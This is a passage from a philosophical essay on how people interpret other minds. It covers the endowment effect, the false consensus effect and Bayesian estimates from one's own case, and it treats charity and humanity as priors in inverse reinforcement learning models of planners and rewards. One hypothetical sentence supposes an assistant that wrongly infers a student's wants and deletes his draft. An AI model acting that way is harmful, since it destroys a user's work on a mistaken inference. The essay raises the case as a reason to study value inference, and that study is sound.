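The endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it, is a better example for the argument from error. Nichols and colleagues describe an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, who let university students examine a mug with the school's logo. About half of the students then imagined owning the mug and marked whether they would keep it or trade it for each of 40 amounts from 25 cents to $10. Soon afterwards, everyone received a mug and made the same choices for real. In one group, students predicted on average that they would trade the mug for $3.73, but they wanted $5.40 once they owned it. Those who had made no prediction wanted $6.46.

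Each of these students was predicting her own behaviour, so a simulation theorist cannot blame the errors on a difference in how predictor and predicted make decisions. The theorist can only blame the pretence, and Nichols and colleagues think it implausible that people cannot pretend to own a mug they have just handled. If pretence fails even in this case, they say, it is a mystery how we so often predict each other correctly.

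This is less puzzling if pretence works well for some mental states and badly for others. A student can pretend to believe that the mug is hers without feeling any attachment to it. Most everyday predictions, such as whether a colleague will come to lunch, do not depend on such attachment. Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein (2000) found similar errors when people judged others rather than themselves. Owners of an object overestimated how similar buyers' valuations would be to their own, and buyers made the same mistake about owners. These errors cost people money in a market, and arose partly because people misjudged what they themselves would feel in the other role.

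These results are therefore evidence for self-projection and against accurate simulation. A buyer who relied on a general theory of prices might guess too high or too low, but one who starts from her own feeling about the mug will underestimate an owner's price. She uses herself as the model, as Grandy said we do, but cannot fully put herself in the owner's position.

### Errors that lean one way

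In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) focuses on which mistakes people make rather than whether they make any. She uses the analogy of a rubber ring that slides down a spiral waterslide and shoots off the end. Many people draw the ring continuing on a curve, although it would leave in a straight line. Someone who tested a small ring on a model slide might mark the landing place carelessly, but their errors would scatter around the right answer. When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, they are probably relying on a mistaken theory.

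One of Saxe's examples is an experiment by Ted Ruffman. A four-year-old and an adult sit in front of two dishes, a round one that holds red and green beads and a square one that holds only yellow beads. Both see the experimenter move a bead from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say red, and none say yellow. Children should say that the adult doesn't know if they put themselves in the adult's place, or green if they project their own knowledge. Saxe concludes that the children follow a simple and false rule, that a person who doesn't know something gets it wrong.

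She finds another mistaken rule in three-year-olds. Researchers showed them pairs of objects that differed only in how they looked, such as a clean and a dirty sock, or only in how they felt, such as a warm and a cold cup of water. The children looked at each pair without touching it and felt it without seeing it. Two puppets then investigated one of the objects, one blindfolded and the other with his hands in his pockets. Although the children had just used their own eyes and hands, they did no better than chance at saying whether a puppet could tell, for instance, that the water was warm just by feeling it, or which way of finding out was best. This may be partly because the questions are hard for a three-year-old.

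Adults make mistakes too, usually by expecting others to be more reasonable and decent than they are. In Stanley Milgram's famous experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks, which were fake. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (Short and Riggs, 2016) reports that 26 of 40 participants continued to the strongest shock. Milgram had described the procedure to fourteen psychology students at Yale and asked how many people out of 100 would go that far. None guessed more than three.

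But people do not always expect too much of each other. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often each was responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. The spouses claimed as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but each predicted that the other would claim more of the good and less of the bad. Undergraduates who had never met the couples expected even more self-serving answers.

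This is the most difficult result for either principle. An observer who presumed that spouses judge fairly would have predicted their answers correctly. So would an observer who consulted her own mind, since each spouse had just answered the same questions without favouring themselves. The observers seem to have relied on the popular belief that people take credit and avoid blame, which was false in this case.

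### What goes into the pretence

Simulation theorists usually answer that the process was sound and the inputs were wrong. Saxe accepts this answer for the "curse of knowledge", our habit of assuming that other people know what we know. An observer who forgets to set her own knowledge aside will make this mistake. But Saxe thinks the answer fails for the beads and the couples unless somebody explains why the inputs were wrong in that particular way.

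Heal bases her explanation on her view that a simulator can follow only steps that make sense to him. Real beliefs and desires can affect us in irrational ways, but she thinks pretend ones generally cannot. Owning a mug does not make it better, so someone who only imagines owning it has no reason to want it more and does not predict the higher price.

Stich and Nichols object that Heal stretches the word "rational" to fit the results. They cite an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about two men who share a car to the airport and miss their flights. One man's flight left on time, half an hour before they arrived, and the other's left late, only five minutes before. In the experiment, 96 per cent of people said that the man who missed his flight by five minutes would be more upset. They were probably right, but he has no better reason to be upset than the other man. A second case concerns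 Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stich and Nichols found in informal tests that observers predict this mistake well. If people can predict the error about Linda but not the price of a mug, calling one error more irrational than the other does not explain the difference.

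They suggest keeping the useful part of Heal's idea. Some mental processes respond to pretend beliefs and desires and others do not, and we can find out which only by experiment. They acknowledge that this makes simulation harder to test, because its defenders can explain any wrong prediction by saying that the relevant process does not respond to pretence. They add that theory-theory is no easier to test, because its defenders can always say that the observer's theory was incomplete.

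Short and Riggs propose, more specifically, that an observer leaves the subject's biases out of her simulation, often because she does not share his emotional state. Milgram's students could reflect calmly on a written description, while the participants faced a man in a white coat who insisted that they go on. Fourteen of the 40 participants showed nervous laughter, and three had uncontrollable seizures. Psychology students who watched the sessions in secret had all the facts, including that the shocks were fake, but they were under no pressure themselves and were still astonished at how far people went.

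This fits Milgram's experiment well, and it also fits the mug experiment, since the students who predicted their own prices were not yet attached to the mugs. It works less well for belief perseverance, another example that Stich and Nichols had used. People took a test that seemed to show they were unusually good or bad at a task. The experimenters then explained that the test was bogus, but people went on believing the results. When Stich and Nichols asked students to predict this, most of the predictions were wrong. A person who has just heard that he has a rare talent may well feel something that an observer does not, but nobody has shown that this feeling sustains the belief.

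Observers' success in predicting answers to the Linda problem limits the proposal further. If simulation always left out other people's biases, observers could not make those predictions by simulation. They can if the problem strikes them as it strikes everyone else who reads it, and Short and Riggs can accept this explanation because reading about Linda involves no pressure or attachment. The experiment with couples is harder to explain. Short and Riggs think a mismatch of biases can account for excessive cynicism as well as excessive trust. But the observers in that experiment attributed a bias that the spouses lacked, rather than omitting one that they had, and the undergraduates, who had nothing at stake, did so most.

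### How the two principles combine

Saxe proposes a mixture in which a theory of minds controls simulation. People need some idea of how people differ to know which of their own beliefs to set aside, and they may use general beliefs about human reasoning to correct the simulation's results. Saxe concedes that such a mixture could explain all the errors she describes, but says that it loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive. This loss matters only to those who wanted simulation to explain everything. Goldman, as well as Stich and Nichols, had already allowed for combinations of theory and simulation.

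Researchers disagree about which parts of an observer's judgement come from simulation. By 2003 Nichols and Stich had come to think that accurate predictions are probably due to simulation and inaccurate ones are not. Saxe objects that a rough theory can also be right most of the time. The experiments with mugs count against Nichols and Stich's rule too, because people who start from their own feelings and adjust too little are using themselves as the model, yet they get the price wrong.

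Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide, and Stich and Nichols propose two better tests. If people predict others' decisions with the system they use to make their own, damage to that system should impair both abilities, and brain scans should show the same region active during both. Suzuki's results meet the second test for simple rewards. Saxe reports that several other regions, including the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, respond to stories about people's true and false beliefs but not to stories about outdated photographs or about hunger and thirst. These regions are separate from the "mirror system", which responds both when we act and when we watch someone else act. Her findings count against the idea that we read beliefs by mirroring movements, but they do not rule out that we reason about other people's beliefs with the same abilities we use for our own reasoning.

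The principle of humanity fits the evidence on how people actually interpret each other better than strict charity does. Observers start from their own view of the world and their own values, and they readily attribute mistakes that they find natural, such as the one about Linda. They also presume that people pursue their goals efficiently, and they hold on to this presumption too long when the person they are judging is under a pressure or has an attachment that the observers do not feel. In those cases an observer who consults her own mind will sound much like a believer in charity, because she is calm and uninvolved and can find no reason to do anything foolish. Neither principle covers the popular generalisations that people add, such as that spouses flatter themselves.

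Nearly all these experiments measure how well people predict something researchers can check, such as a price, a choice or an answer. Loewenstein and Adler could show that students were wrong about the price they would ask for a mug, but they could not show in the same way whether the mug was really worth $3.73 or $5.40 to the student who gave both figures. The higher price reflects what she wants if owning the mug taught her how much she liked it, but the lower one does if ownership distorted her judgement. An observer who had predicted both figures perfectly would still not know which explanation was right.

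## When one's own case is evidence about others

People tend to start from themselves when they interpret others, and they often adjust too little. This does not mean they should start somewhere else. An interpreter who knows nothing about a stranger still knows how one human being, herself, thinks and chooses, and that is some evidence about the stranger. How much it should count depends on what she is trying to find out.

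Philosophers took up the matter because of a more basic doubt about whether other people have minds at all. The traditional reply, which Philosophy Talk traces to John Stuart Mill, is an argument from analogy. McGinn sets out its steps in *Our Knowledge of Other Minds*. I see someone wince and clutch her foot, for instance. I know that when I behave like that, I am in pain, so I conclude that she is in pain.

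The usual complaint is that I have checked the link between behaviour and mental state in only one person. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard objects that nobody can legitimately reason from a single, apparently unrepresentative case to a conclusion about many. A handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) summarises a comparison by John Wisdom. Someone sees lights behind the blinds across the street, hears the clatter of cups, and infers that the neighbours are having tea. The inference would not persuade a person who had never left her own house.

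A. J. Ayer and Stuart Hampshire replied that each of us has observed the link between mental states and behavior many times, in many situations. *Analogies and Other Minds* argues that this does not help, because all the observations come from one person and so provide very little evidence about anyone else.

The complaint is that one case is a small sample and may also be unrepresentative. Once an interpreter grants that other people have minds, she can quantify the first problem, and psychologists have argued for decades about what the number should be.

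### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked Stanford students to estimate how many of their peers would make a given choice and to say what they would choose themselves. In one study, 320 students each read one of four stories. One story was about a shopper who praises a supermarket to a stranger, learns that a crew has filmed him, and has to decide whether to let the supermarket use the film in a commercial.

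People might answer differently when nothing is at stake, so the researchers also made a real request. They asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse and still receive their course credit. The table gives results from three of the stories and from the real request.

| Choice | Students who made it | Their estimate of how many would | Estimate by those who chose otherwise |
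| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow the commercial | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real request) | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Wear "Repent" (real request) | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

In every row, the students who made a choice thought it more common than the others did. The students who preferred to write alone still underestimated the size of their own majority, although the name "false consensus" suggests that people always exaggerate how many others agree with them. Ross and colleagues define the effect as a difference between the two groups' estimates. If the groups disagree about the same population, at least one must be wrong.

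The effect also extends to tastes and habits. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5 per cent of students shared their preference, while those who preferred white estimated that 37.4 per cent preferred brown. Of 34 such items, 32 showed a difference in the expected direction. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a later meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues that covered 115 tests from 23 studies and found an effect of moderate size.

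Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. We mix with people like ourselves, so the cases we know are a biased sample. Our own choice is also the easiest one to imagine making. And we fill in the details of a situation in our own way, then assume that others picture it the same way. A student who pictures his friends jeering at the sandwich board will refuse to wear it and expect others to refuse. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this last explanation, since the effect tends to be larger when the options are more open to interpretation. So some people who seem to have chosen differently from us understood the options differently.

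### What a sample of one is worth

Two people can disagree about a population without either reasoning badly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended the students on these grounds in 1989. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, illustrate the point with a woman who enjoys Bergman's films and a fiancé who does not. She thinks the films are more popular than he does. If neither knows the other's taste, they have different evidence and should give different estimates.

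We can calculate how different the estimates should be. Suppose Tom, who does not buy lottery tickets, wants to estimate the share of people in his town who don't buy them either. Call this share p. He has no idea what it is, so he treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes his first estimate 1/2. Then he considers his own case. If he is an ordinary resident, the chance that he would turn out to be a non-buyer is p itself. A share of 80 per cent therefore becomes four times as likely as a share of 20 per cent. Averaging over all the possible shares with these new weights gives

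∫₀¹ p · p dp ÷ ∫₀¹ p dp = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

A ticket buyer who reasons in the same way will expect only 1/3 of the town to be non-buyers. So if two people choose differently and know nothing else, their estimates should differ by about 33 percentage points. The gap averaged 29 points across the two signs in the real sandwich-board experiment and 17 points across the four stories. Both gaps are smaller than 33 points, so by this standard the students did not project too much.

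The standard is generous because students know something about each other. They have presumably seen how their classmates react to embarrassing requests, and the more they know, the less their own case should matter. If Tom finds out about n other residents and k of them are non-buyers, his estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2). His own case adds one to both k and n.

| Other residents | Non-buyers among them | Estimate without Tom's own case | Estimate with it |
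| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 20 | 6 | 7/22 = 0.32 | 8/23 = 0.35 |
| 100 | 30 | 31/102 = 0.30 | 32/103 = 0.31 |

With no other evidence, Tom's own case moves his estimate by 17 points. When he already has evidence from 20 other people, his own case moves it by three points, and with evidence from 100, by less than one. This holds only if he chooses the others at random. Twenty friends who share his opinion of lotteries would mislead him and also make him more confident.

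### Giving oneself too much weight

Krueger and Clement tested whether people treat themselves as one case among many. In one experiment, 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". They then saw the answer of another person, whom the computer had supposedly picked at random from earlier participants, and estimated how many people would agree. Each answer is a single observation, so the two should have counted equally. But students who agreed gave estimates 21 points higher than those who disagreed, while the other person's answer changed estimates by less than 10 points.

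In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich board and then learned that one, then three, and finally twenty randomly met participants had all agreed to wear it. After hearing about all twenty, students who would have agreed estimated the rate of agreement at 67 per cent, and those who would have refused estimated it at 52 per cent. This 15-point gap was too large, since a difference of one observation in twenty would justify a gap of less than 5 points.

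This second result has more than one possible explanation. The formula gives about 95 per cent after twenty unanimous cases, so both groups gave far too little weight to what they had learned about others. But someone who distrusts the reports about the twenty has reason to keep relying on herself. People are also too cautious when they have no stake in the answer. When students in the same experiment imagined drawing twenty blue chips in a row from an urn, they estimated that 84 per cent of the chips were blue, although the formula again gives 95. The comparison between a person's own answer and one other person's is therefore better evidence that people give their own answers too much weight.

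The habit is also hard to break. Before students judged 40 statements from a personality test, Krueger and Clement warned some of them about the bias. They also showed some the correct figure after each estimate. Neither the warning nor the feedback significantly reduced the bias, even when combined. Students whose answers were typical of the population had good reason to project more than the others. They did not, so they apparently had little idea how typical they were.

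Even so, these students would have been less accurate if they had ignored their own answers. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true figures, and this fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, found something similar on a larger scale when he asked people to predict the attitudes of their spouse, their fellow graduate students, or the average married American consumer. Overall, 65 per cent would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight, because they had trouble identifying other useful information and using it consistently.

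The two studies are compatible. Relying on one's own case works better than using other information badly, but not as well as using good data well.

### When similarity is a reasonable assumption

Hoch's results varied greatly with whose attitudes participants were predicting. Among those judging consumers, 63 per cent projected too much, compared with 24 per cent of those judging their spouses and 16 per cent of those judging fellow students. A graduate student's own attitudes are reasonable evidence of what other graduate students think, but not of what married consumers think.

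In the lottery calculation, this is the assumption that Tom is an ordinary resident. Shared biology supports it for responses that depend on traits that vary little between people. Tom can be fairly sure that others dislike being cold and find it hard to think when they are tired. A similar upbringing supports it for what people learn, such as which remarks are rude or how much a wedding matters. Someone who grew up elsewhere may be a poor guide to these things but still a good guide to pain.

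The assumption fails when the interpreter knows of a difference that is relevant to the choice. Tom should not use himself as a sample of compulsive gamblers, or of people whose rent is due. It can also fail between two people of the same age, town and background, because they may be in different states. Students who did not yet own a mug misjudged the price at which they would sell it once they did, though nothing else about them had changed.

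People do make some allowance for group membership. In earlier work that Krueger and Clement report, people projected too much onto the general population and onto their own sex, but not onto groups they did not belong to. But belonging to the same group is only a rough sign of similarity. Two sisters may agree about almost everything except gambling, and their agreement on other matters will not help one understand why the other buys lottery tickets.

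### Choices, and the wants behind them

When Tom estimates what people do, he can almost ignore his own case once he has data on enough of his neighbours. If 14 out of 20 buy tickets, he should expect a new neighbour to buy them too, even though he never would himself.

Such data can also correct his view of Ana's character. Ross and colleagues asked students to rate the personalities of one person who had agreed to wear the sandwich board and one who had refused. Students who had themselves refused saw the wearer as further from average than the refuser, while students who had agreed saw little difference. In the sandwich-board studies, the students' own choice no longer had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for how common the students thought each choice was. Tom might likewise think Ana peculiar until he learns that most people on the street do what she does.

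But he will not learn why she does it, since by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem no amount of behaviour can separate a person's planner (how she chooses) from her reward function (what she wants). A survey of the whole country would fit any mixture of people who enjoy the draw and people who overrate the odds. Knowing that the habit is common doesn't help him either, since both pleasures and mistakes can be common.

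To estimate how many buyers overrate their chances, Tom needs cases in which he knows why someone bought a ticket. His own may be one. Suppose he bought tickets as a student and knows he did so because he overrated his chances. If he starts with no idea what share of buyers do this, and takes himself to be an ordinary buyer, the earlier calculation applies and he should expect the share to be 2/3. By the same reasoning, his sister, who knows she bought tickets for the thrill, should expect it to be 1/3.

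More data would not bring Tom and his sister closer to agreeing on why people buy tickets. When a buyer and a non-buyer estimate how many people buy tickets, they start 33 points apart, but the gap shrinks to about four points after they learn about the same 20 residents. Tom and his sister also start 33 points apart, and they stay there however many purchases they watch, because no purchase supports one explanation over the other. Each person's own case therefore keeps the full weight that a sample of one has when there is no other evidence.

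All this depends on Tom knowing why he bought his tickets. If he had only a record of his purchases, he would be one more buyer whose behaviour fits both readings. So our own case helps to separate wants from errors only if we know our own wants and errors other than by observing what we do. The argument from analogy requires this too, since it starts from a link between behaviour and mental state that we already know in ourselves. Whether self-knowledge is good enough for this is a further question.

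People do seem to project onto others the link between their wants and choices, not only the choices. In *Conditional Projection*, Orhun and Urminsky (2013) surveyed American voters before the 2008 presidential election. Obama voters who thought better of McCain believed that McCain voters thought better of Obama. They used their opinion of the candidate they rejected to judge what the other side thought of the candidate it rejected, rather than simply projecting their own opinion of Obama or assuming the opposite. They assumed that liking led to choosing in the same way for everyone.

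This is close to what Grandy recommended, since it projects a relation between attitudes and actions onto people whose attitudes are different. But respondents to the surveys reported how much they liked each candidate and whom they would choose, not whether anyone had chosen by mistake, so the results do not show how people decide which part of a choice to attribute to error.

Tom could also ask his neighbours why they buy tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* mentions a recent suggestion that testimony can be a basic source of knowledge about another mind. If each of the 14 buyers knows her own reasons and reports them honestly, Tom has 14 informative cases besides his own, which will soon settle his disagreement with his sister. But the theorem applies to answers as well as purchases, so Tom has to assume that a neighbour knows what she wants and is being honest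 before he can count her answer as evidence.

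## Both principles as priors in algorithms that infer values

A program that infers what Ana wants also has to start from assumptions about her mind, and its programmer has to state them as numbers. We can then calculate how much a conclusion depends on assuming charity or humanity, and whether more evidence would lead to the same conclusion under both.

Most such programs use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish two reasons for doing this. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can use any reward function that leads to good driving, even if the driver cared about something else. But to build an assistant for the driver, the engineer needs to know what the driver wants.

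### Bayes' rule for planners and rewards

Suppose a program considers several planners p and several reward functions R. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each pair after the program has observed some behaviour is

P(p, R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | p, R) × P(p) × P(R)

The first term on the right is how likely the behaviour would be if a person with those wants made decisions in that way. P(p) and P(R) are the probabilities that the interpreter gives to each planner and each reward function beforehand, so together they make up the interpretive prior. Multiplying them treats what people want as independent of how well they choose. To get the probability of a reward function alone, the program adds up the results for all the planners:

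P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Σₚ P(behaviour | p, R) P(p)

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this sum is undefined until somebody supplies P(p). A designer therefore has to assume something about how people choose, or the program cannot calculate the sum. Most designers give a single planner a probability of 1.

Charity, as a presumption of rationality, concentrates P(p) on planners that choose well and leaves P(R) open. Humanity in Grandy's sense concentrates P(p) on planners that work as the interpreter's own mind does, including its common mistakes. A stronger form of humanity also concentrates P(R) on wants like the interpreter's own. Lewis's presumption that nobody has a basic craving for mud restricts P(R) much less.

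### The Boltzmann-rational model

Charity usually enters these programs as the assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones but make random errors. The formula is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

Here s is the situation and a is an action. Q*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. β measures how reliably she chooses well. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best action.

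Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's algorithms from 2000 allowed for no errors. Skalse and Abate cite a 2007 paper by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir for the Boltzmann-rational model. They also describe a third common model, due to Brian Ziebart, in which people pursue reward while keeping their choices as random as they can.

When there are only two options, the formula becomes

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

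where d is how much better buying is than saving. If βd is 2.2, Ana buys nine times in ten, and if it is −2.2, she buys once in ten. A negative β describes someone who prefers whatever is worse for her, as in reading C.

In this model, errors are common when the options are nearly equal and rare when much is at stake, and an error on one Friday does not make another more likely on the next. Biases persist, so someone who overrates her chances this week will probably do so next week. If Ana wants money and buys a ticket by mistake on one Friday in ten, the chance that she buys on ten Fridays running is one in ten billion. A program that allows only for independent errors will infer that she wants tickets. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. A model might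 predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

### Ana's purchases in numbers

To keep the calculation short, suppose Ana wants either the thrill of the draw or money, and she has one of three planners. The table gives the chance that she buys a ticket on a given Friday.

| Planner | If she wants the thrill | If she wants money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 0.9 | 0.1 |
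| Human-like | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Perverse | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With the human-like planner, she overrates small chances, so she usually buys whichever she wants. With the perverse planner, she usually acts against her own wants.

A charitable interpreter gives the rational planner a probability of 0.9 and the human-like planner 0.1. He considers the two wants equally likely. Averaging over the planners, he finds the chance of a purchase under each want:

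- Thrill: (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90
- Money: (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

After one purchase, the probability that Ana wants the thrill is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.18), or 0.83.

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity, and knows that she overrates small chances, might assign a probability of 0.2 to the rational planner and 0.8 to the human-like planner. The probability of a purchase is then 0.90 if Ana wants the thrill and (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.74 if Ana wants money. After the purchase, the probability that Ana wants the thrill is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.74), or 0.55, hardly more than before.

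For a longer run of purchases, each interpreter raises the chances in the first table to the power of the number of Fridays before averaging. The next table shows the resulting probability that Ana wants the thrill. The interpreter in the third row finds lottery draws dull, so she lowers her prior probability that Ana wants the thrill from 0.5 to 0.2.

| Prior | After one purchase | After two | After very many |
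| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Humanity | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Humanity, with the interpreter's own tastes | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rational and perverse planners, 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The numbers in the first three rows soon stop moving. Repeated purchases quickly rule out a rational planner combined with a desire for money. This leaves three combinations: a rational thrill-seeker, a human-like thrill-seeker and a human-like person who wants money. Each of them gives every purchase the same chance, 0.9, so their relative weights stay where the interpreter first put them. If t is the prior probability of the thrill and h is the weight on the human-like planner, the probability of the thrill tends to

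t / (t + (1 − t)h)

With t at 0.5, this gives 0.91 when h is 0.1 and 0.56 when h is 0.8. With t at 0.2 and h at 0.8, it gives 0.24.

The last row shows what happens without any presumption of rationality. A rational thrill-seeker and a perverse person who wants money behave identically, so the evidence never favours either, even if Ana skips some Fridays. An interpreter who starts with a probability of 0.6 for the rational planner and 0.4 for the perverse one will still assign a probability of 0.6 that Ana wants the thrill after many purchases.

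People who begin with different priors usually come to agree as they see more of the same evidence. After many purchases, these interpreters all give a 0.9 chance that Ana will buy again next Friday, so they could never settle their dispute by betting on what she will do. But the choice of prior still affects how an assistant treats her, since one that uses the first prior would leave her alone and one that uses the third would explain the odds.

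Another kind of evidence can lead interpreters to agree, provided they already agree on what it would mean. Suppose the first two interpreters both expect a lesson on the odds to reduce a human-like money-seeker's chance of buying to 0.1 and leave a thrill-seeker's at 0.9. Ana has the lesson and then skips two Fridays. The probability that she wanted the thrill falls from 0.91 to 0.11 for the charitable interpreter and from 0.56 to 0.02 for the other, so both now think she wanted money. They agree only because both assumed that the lesson would not change her tastes.

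Some situations also reveal more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which people must trade one kind of mistake against another. A doctor who can always tell who is ill will treat exactly those people, however bad she considers each mistake. If she is unsure, and starts treating once the chance of illness reaches 20 per cent, she apparently considers a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make preferences easier to identify, and that preferences can be identified exactly even when the person does not decide optimally. This still requires restricting the ways in which she can go wrong, because a doctor with an arbitrary planner could have any threshold, whatever her preferences.

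### Allowing for temptation, ignorance and short-sightedness

Designers can widen the prior beyond Boltzmann rationality by adding planners with particular human failings. Evans and colleagues added false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Many people prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A standard model of this pattern, hyperbolic discounting, divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today. From 30 days away, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait but changes her mind when the day comes.

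Only some people foresee such changes of mind. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. The program uses Bayes' rule to weigh combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error. It finds two good explanations for Alice's behavior. Either her choices are very erratic, or she prefers the café and did not foresee the temptation. In the second case she cannot prefer the café by much, or she would have walked past the doughnuts.

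In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A program that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that he prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random error. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because on the day he ate there he took the longer route that avoids temptation. This figure depends on the prior over planners and rises if the designers make very erratic behaviour less likely in that prior.

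Evans and colleagues compared the program with human observers. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought he preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this does not show that most people would agree. Their other experiments give better support. They showed 120 people a trip like Alice's or Beth's, after earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. The highest-rated explanation for Alice's trip was giving in to temptation, and for Beth's it was avoiding temptation. People without this background more often mentioned mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the program also ranked these explanations above temptation.

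These experiments test whether the program interprets people as other people do. Nobody can check what an imaginary diner actually wants, so the experiments used human judgement as the standard of success. A program could meet that standard by sharing the observers' mistakes. Evans and colleagues recognised this problem and listed finding another standard as a priority for further work.

People can also fail to get what they want because planning is hard. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, studied a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one run, a figure that wants the blue gem uses its key on a door that brings it closer, but then can no longer reach the gem. A perfect planner with the same goal would have collected two more keys before opening that door.

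Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program models a planner that looks only a limited distance ahead. The planner explores a random number of possible situations, acts on the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that runs out. Someone who plans this way could easily waste a key while pursuing the blue gem, so the program can infer the goal from the failed attempt. The researchers asked eight people to judge the figure's goal at intervals during ten runs, six of which involved inefficiency or failure. The program's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a program that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The second program did worse partly because it treated turning back as probably a random slip and continued to rate a gem that the figure had abandoned as a plausible goal.

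Eight people is a small sample, and agreement with people is again not the same as accuracy. On a larger set of maze problems, the program had identified the correct gem in 74 per cent of cases by three-quarters of the way through. The Boltzmann-rational program reached 80 per cent, but only because the researchers gave it the complete routes in advance. Both programs were also given the information that the figure wanted exactly one of three gems. This prior over wants rules out, before the figure moves, the possibility that it wanted to waste its keys.

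### Learning how someone plans

Adding failings one at a time works only if the designers choose the right ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late after losing sleep to work on it. He underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that models impatience as the only human failing might infer that he enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete his draft so that he could write it again.

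Shah and colleagues asked whether a program could learn the planner from data instead. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes in a task and a reward function and returns a policy. Because an unrestricted planner can explain any behavior, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then compared two methods, each of which adds a further assumption. In the first, the program is given what the person wants in some of the tasks, learns from these how the person plans, and uses this to infer what the person wants in the rest. In the second, the program isn't given what the person wants in any task. It starts with a network trained to imitate perfect planners, then adjusts the planner and the reward functions together.

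The researchers tested these methods on simulated demonstrators moving around a grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a version that made random errors. To score a method, they let a perfect planner act on the reward function the method had inferred, and measured how much of the true reward the planner collected. The table gives averages over all twelve demonstrators.

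| How the program gets its planner | Share of the possible reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns it from tasks where it knows the wants | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learns it, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. The second method depended heavily on a charitable start, as Henderson's approach to translation does. Without that start, the program collected almost none of the reward (see the last two rows).

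Yet the program without a charitable start, which had collected almost no reward, was better at prediction. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grid and tested how often each program correctly predicted the demonstrator's next action. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, the program without the charitable start was right 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for the program with it. It was also more accurate by about seven to nine percentage points for each of the five biased demonstrators that made no random errors.

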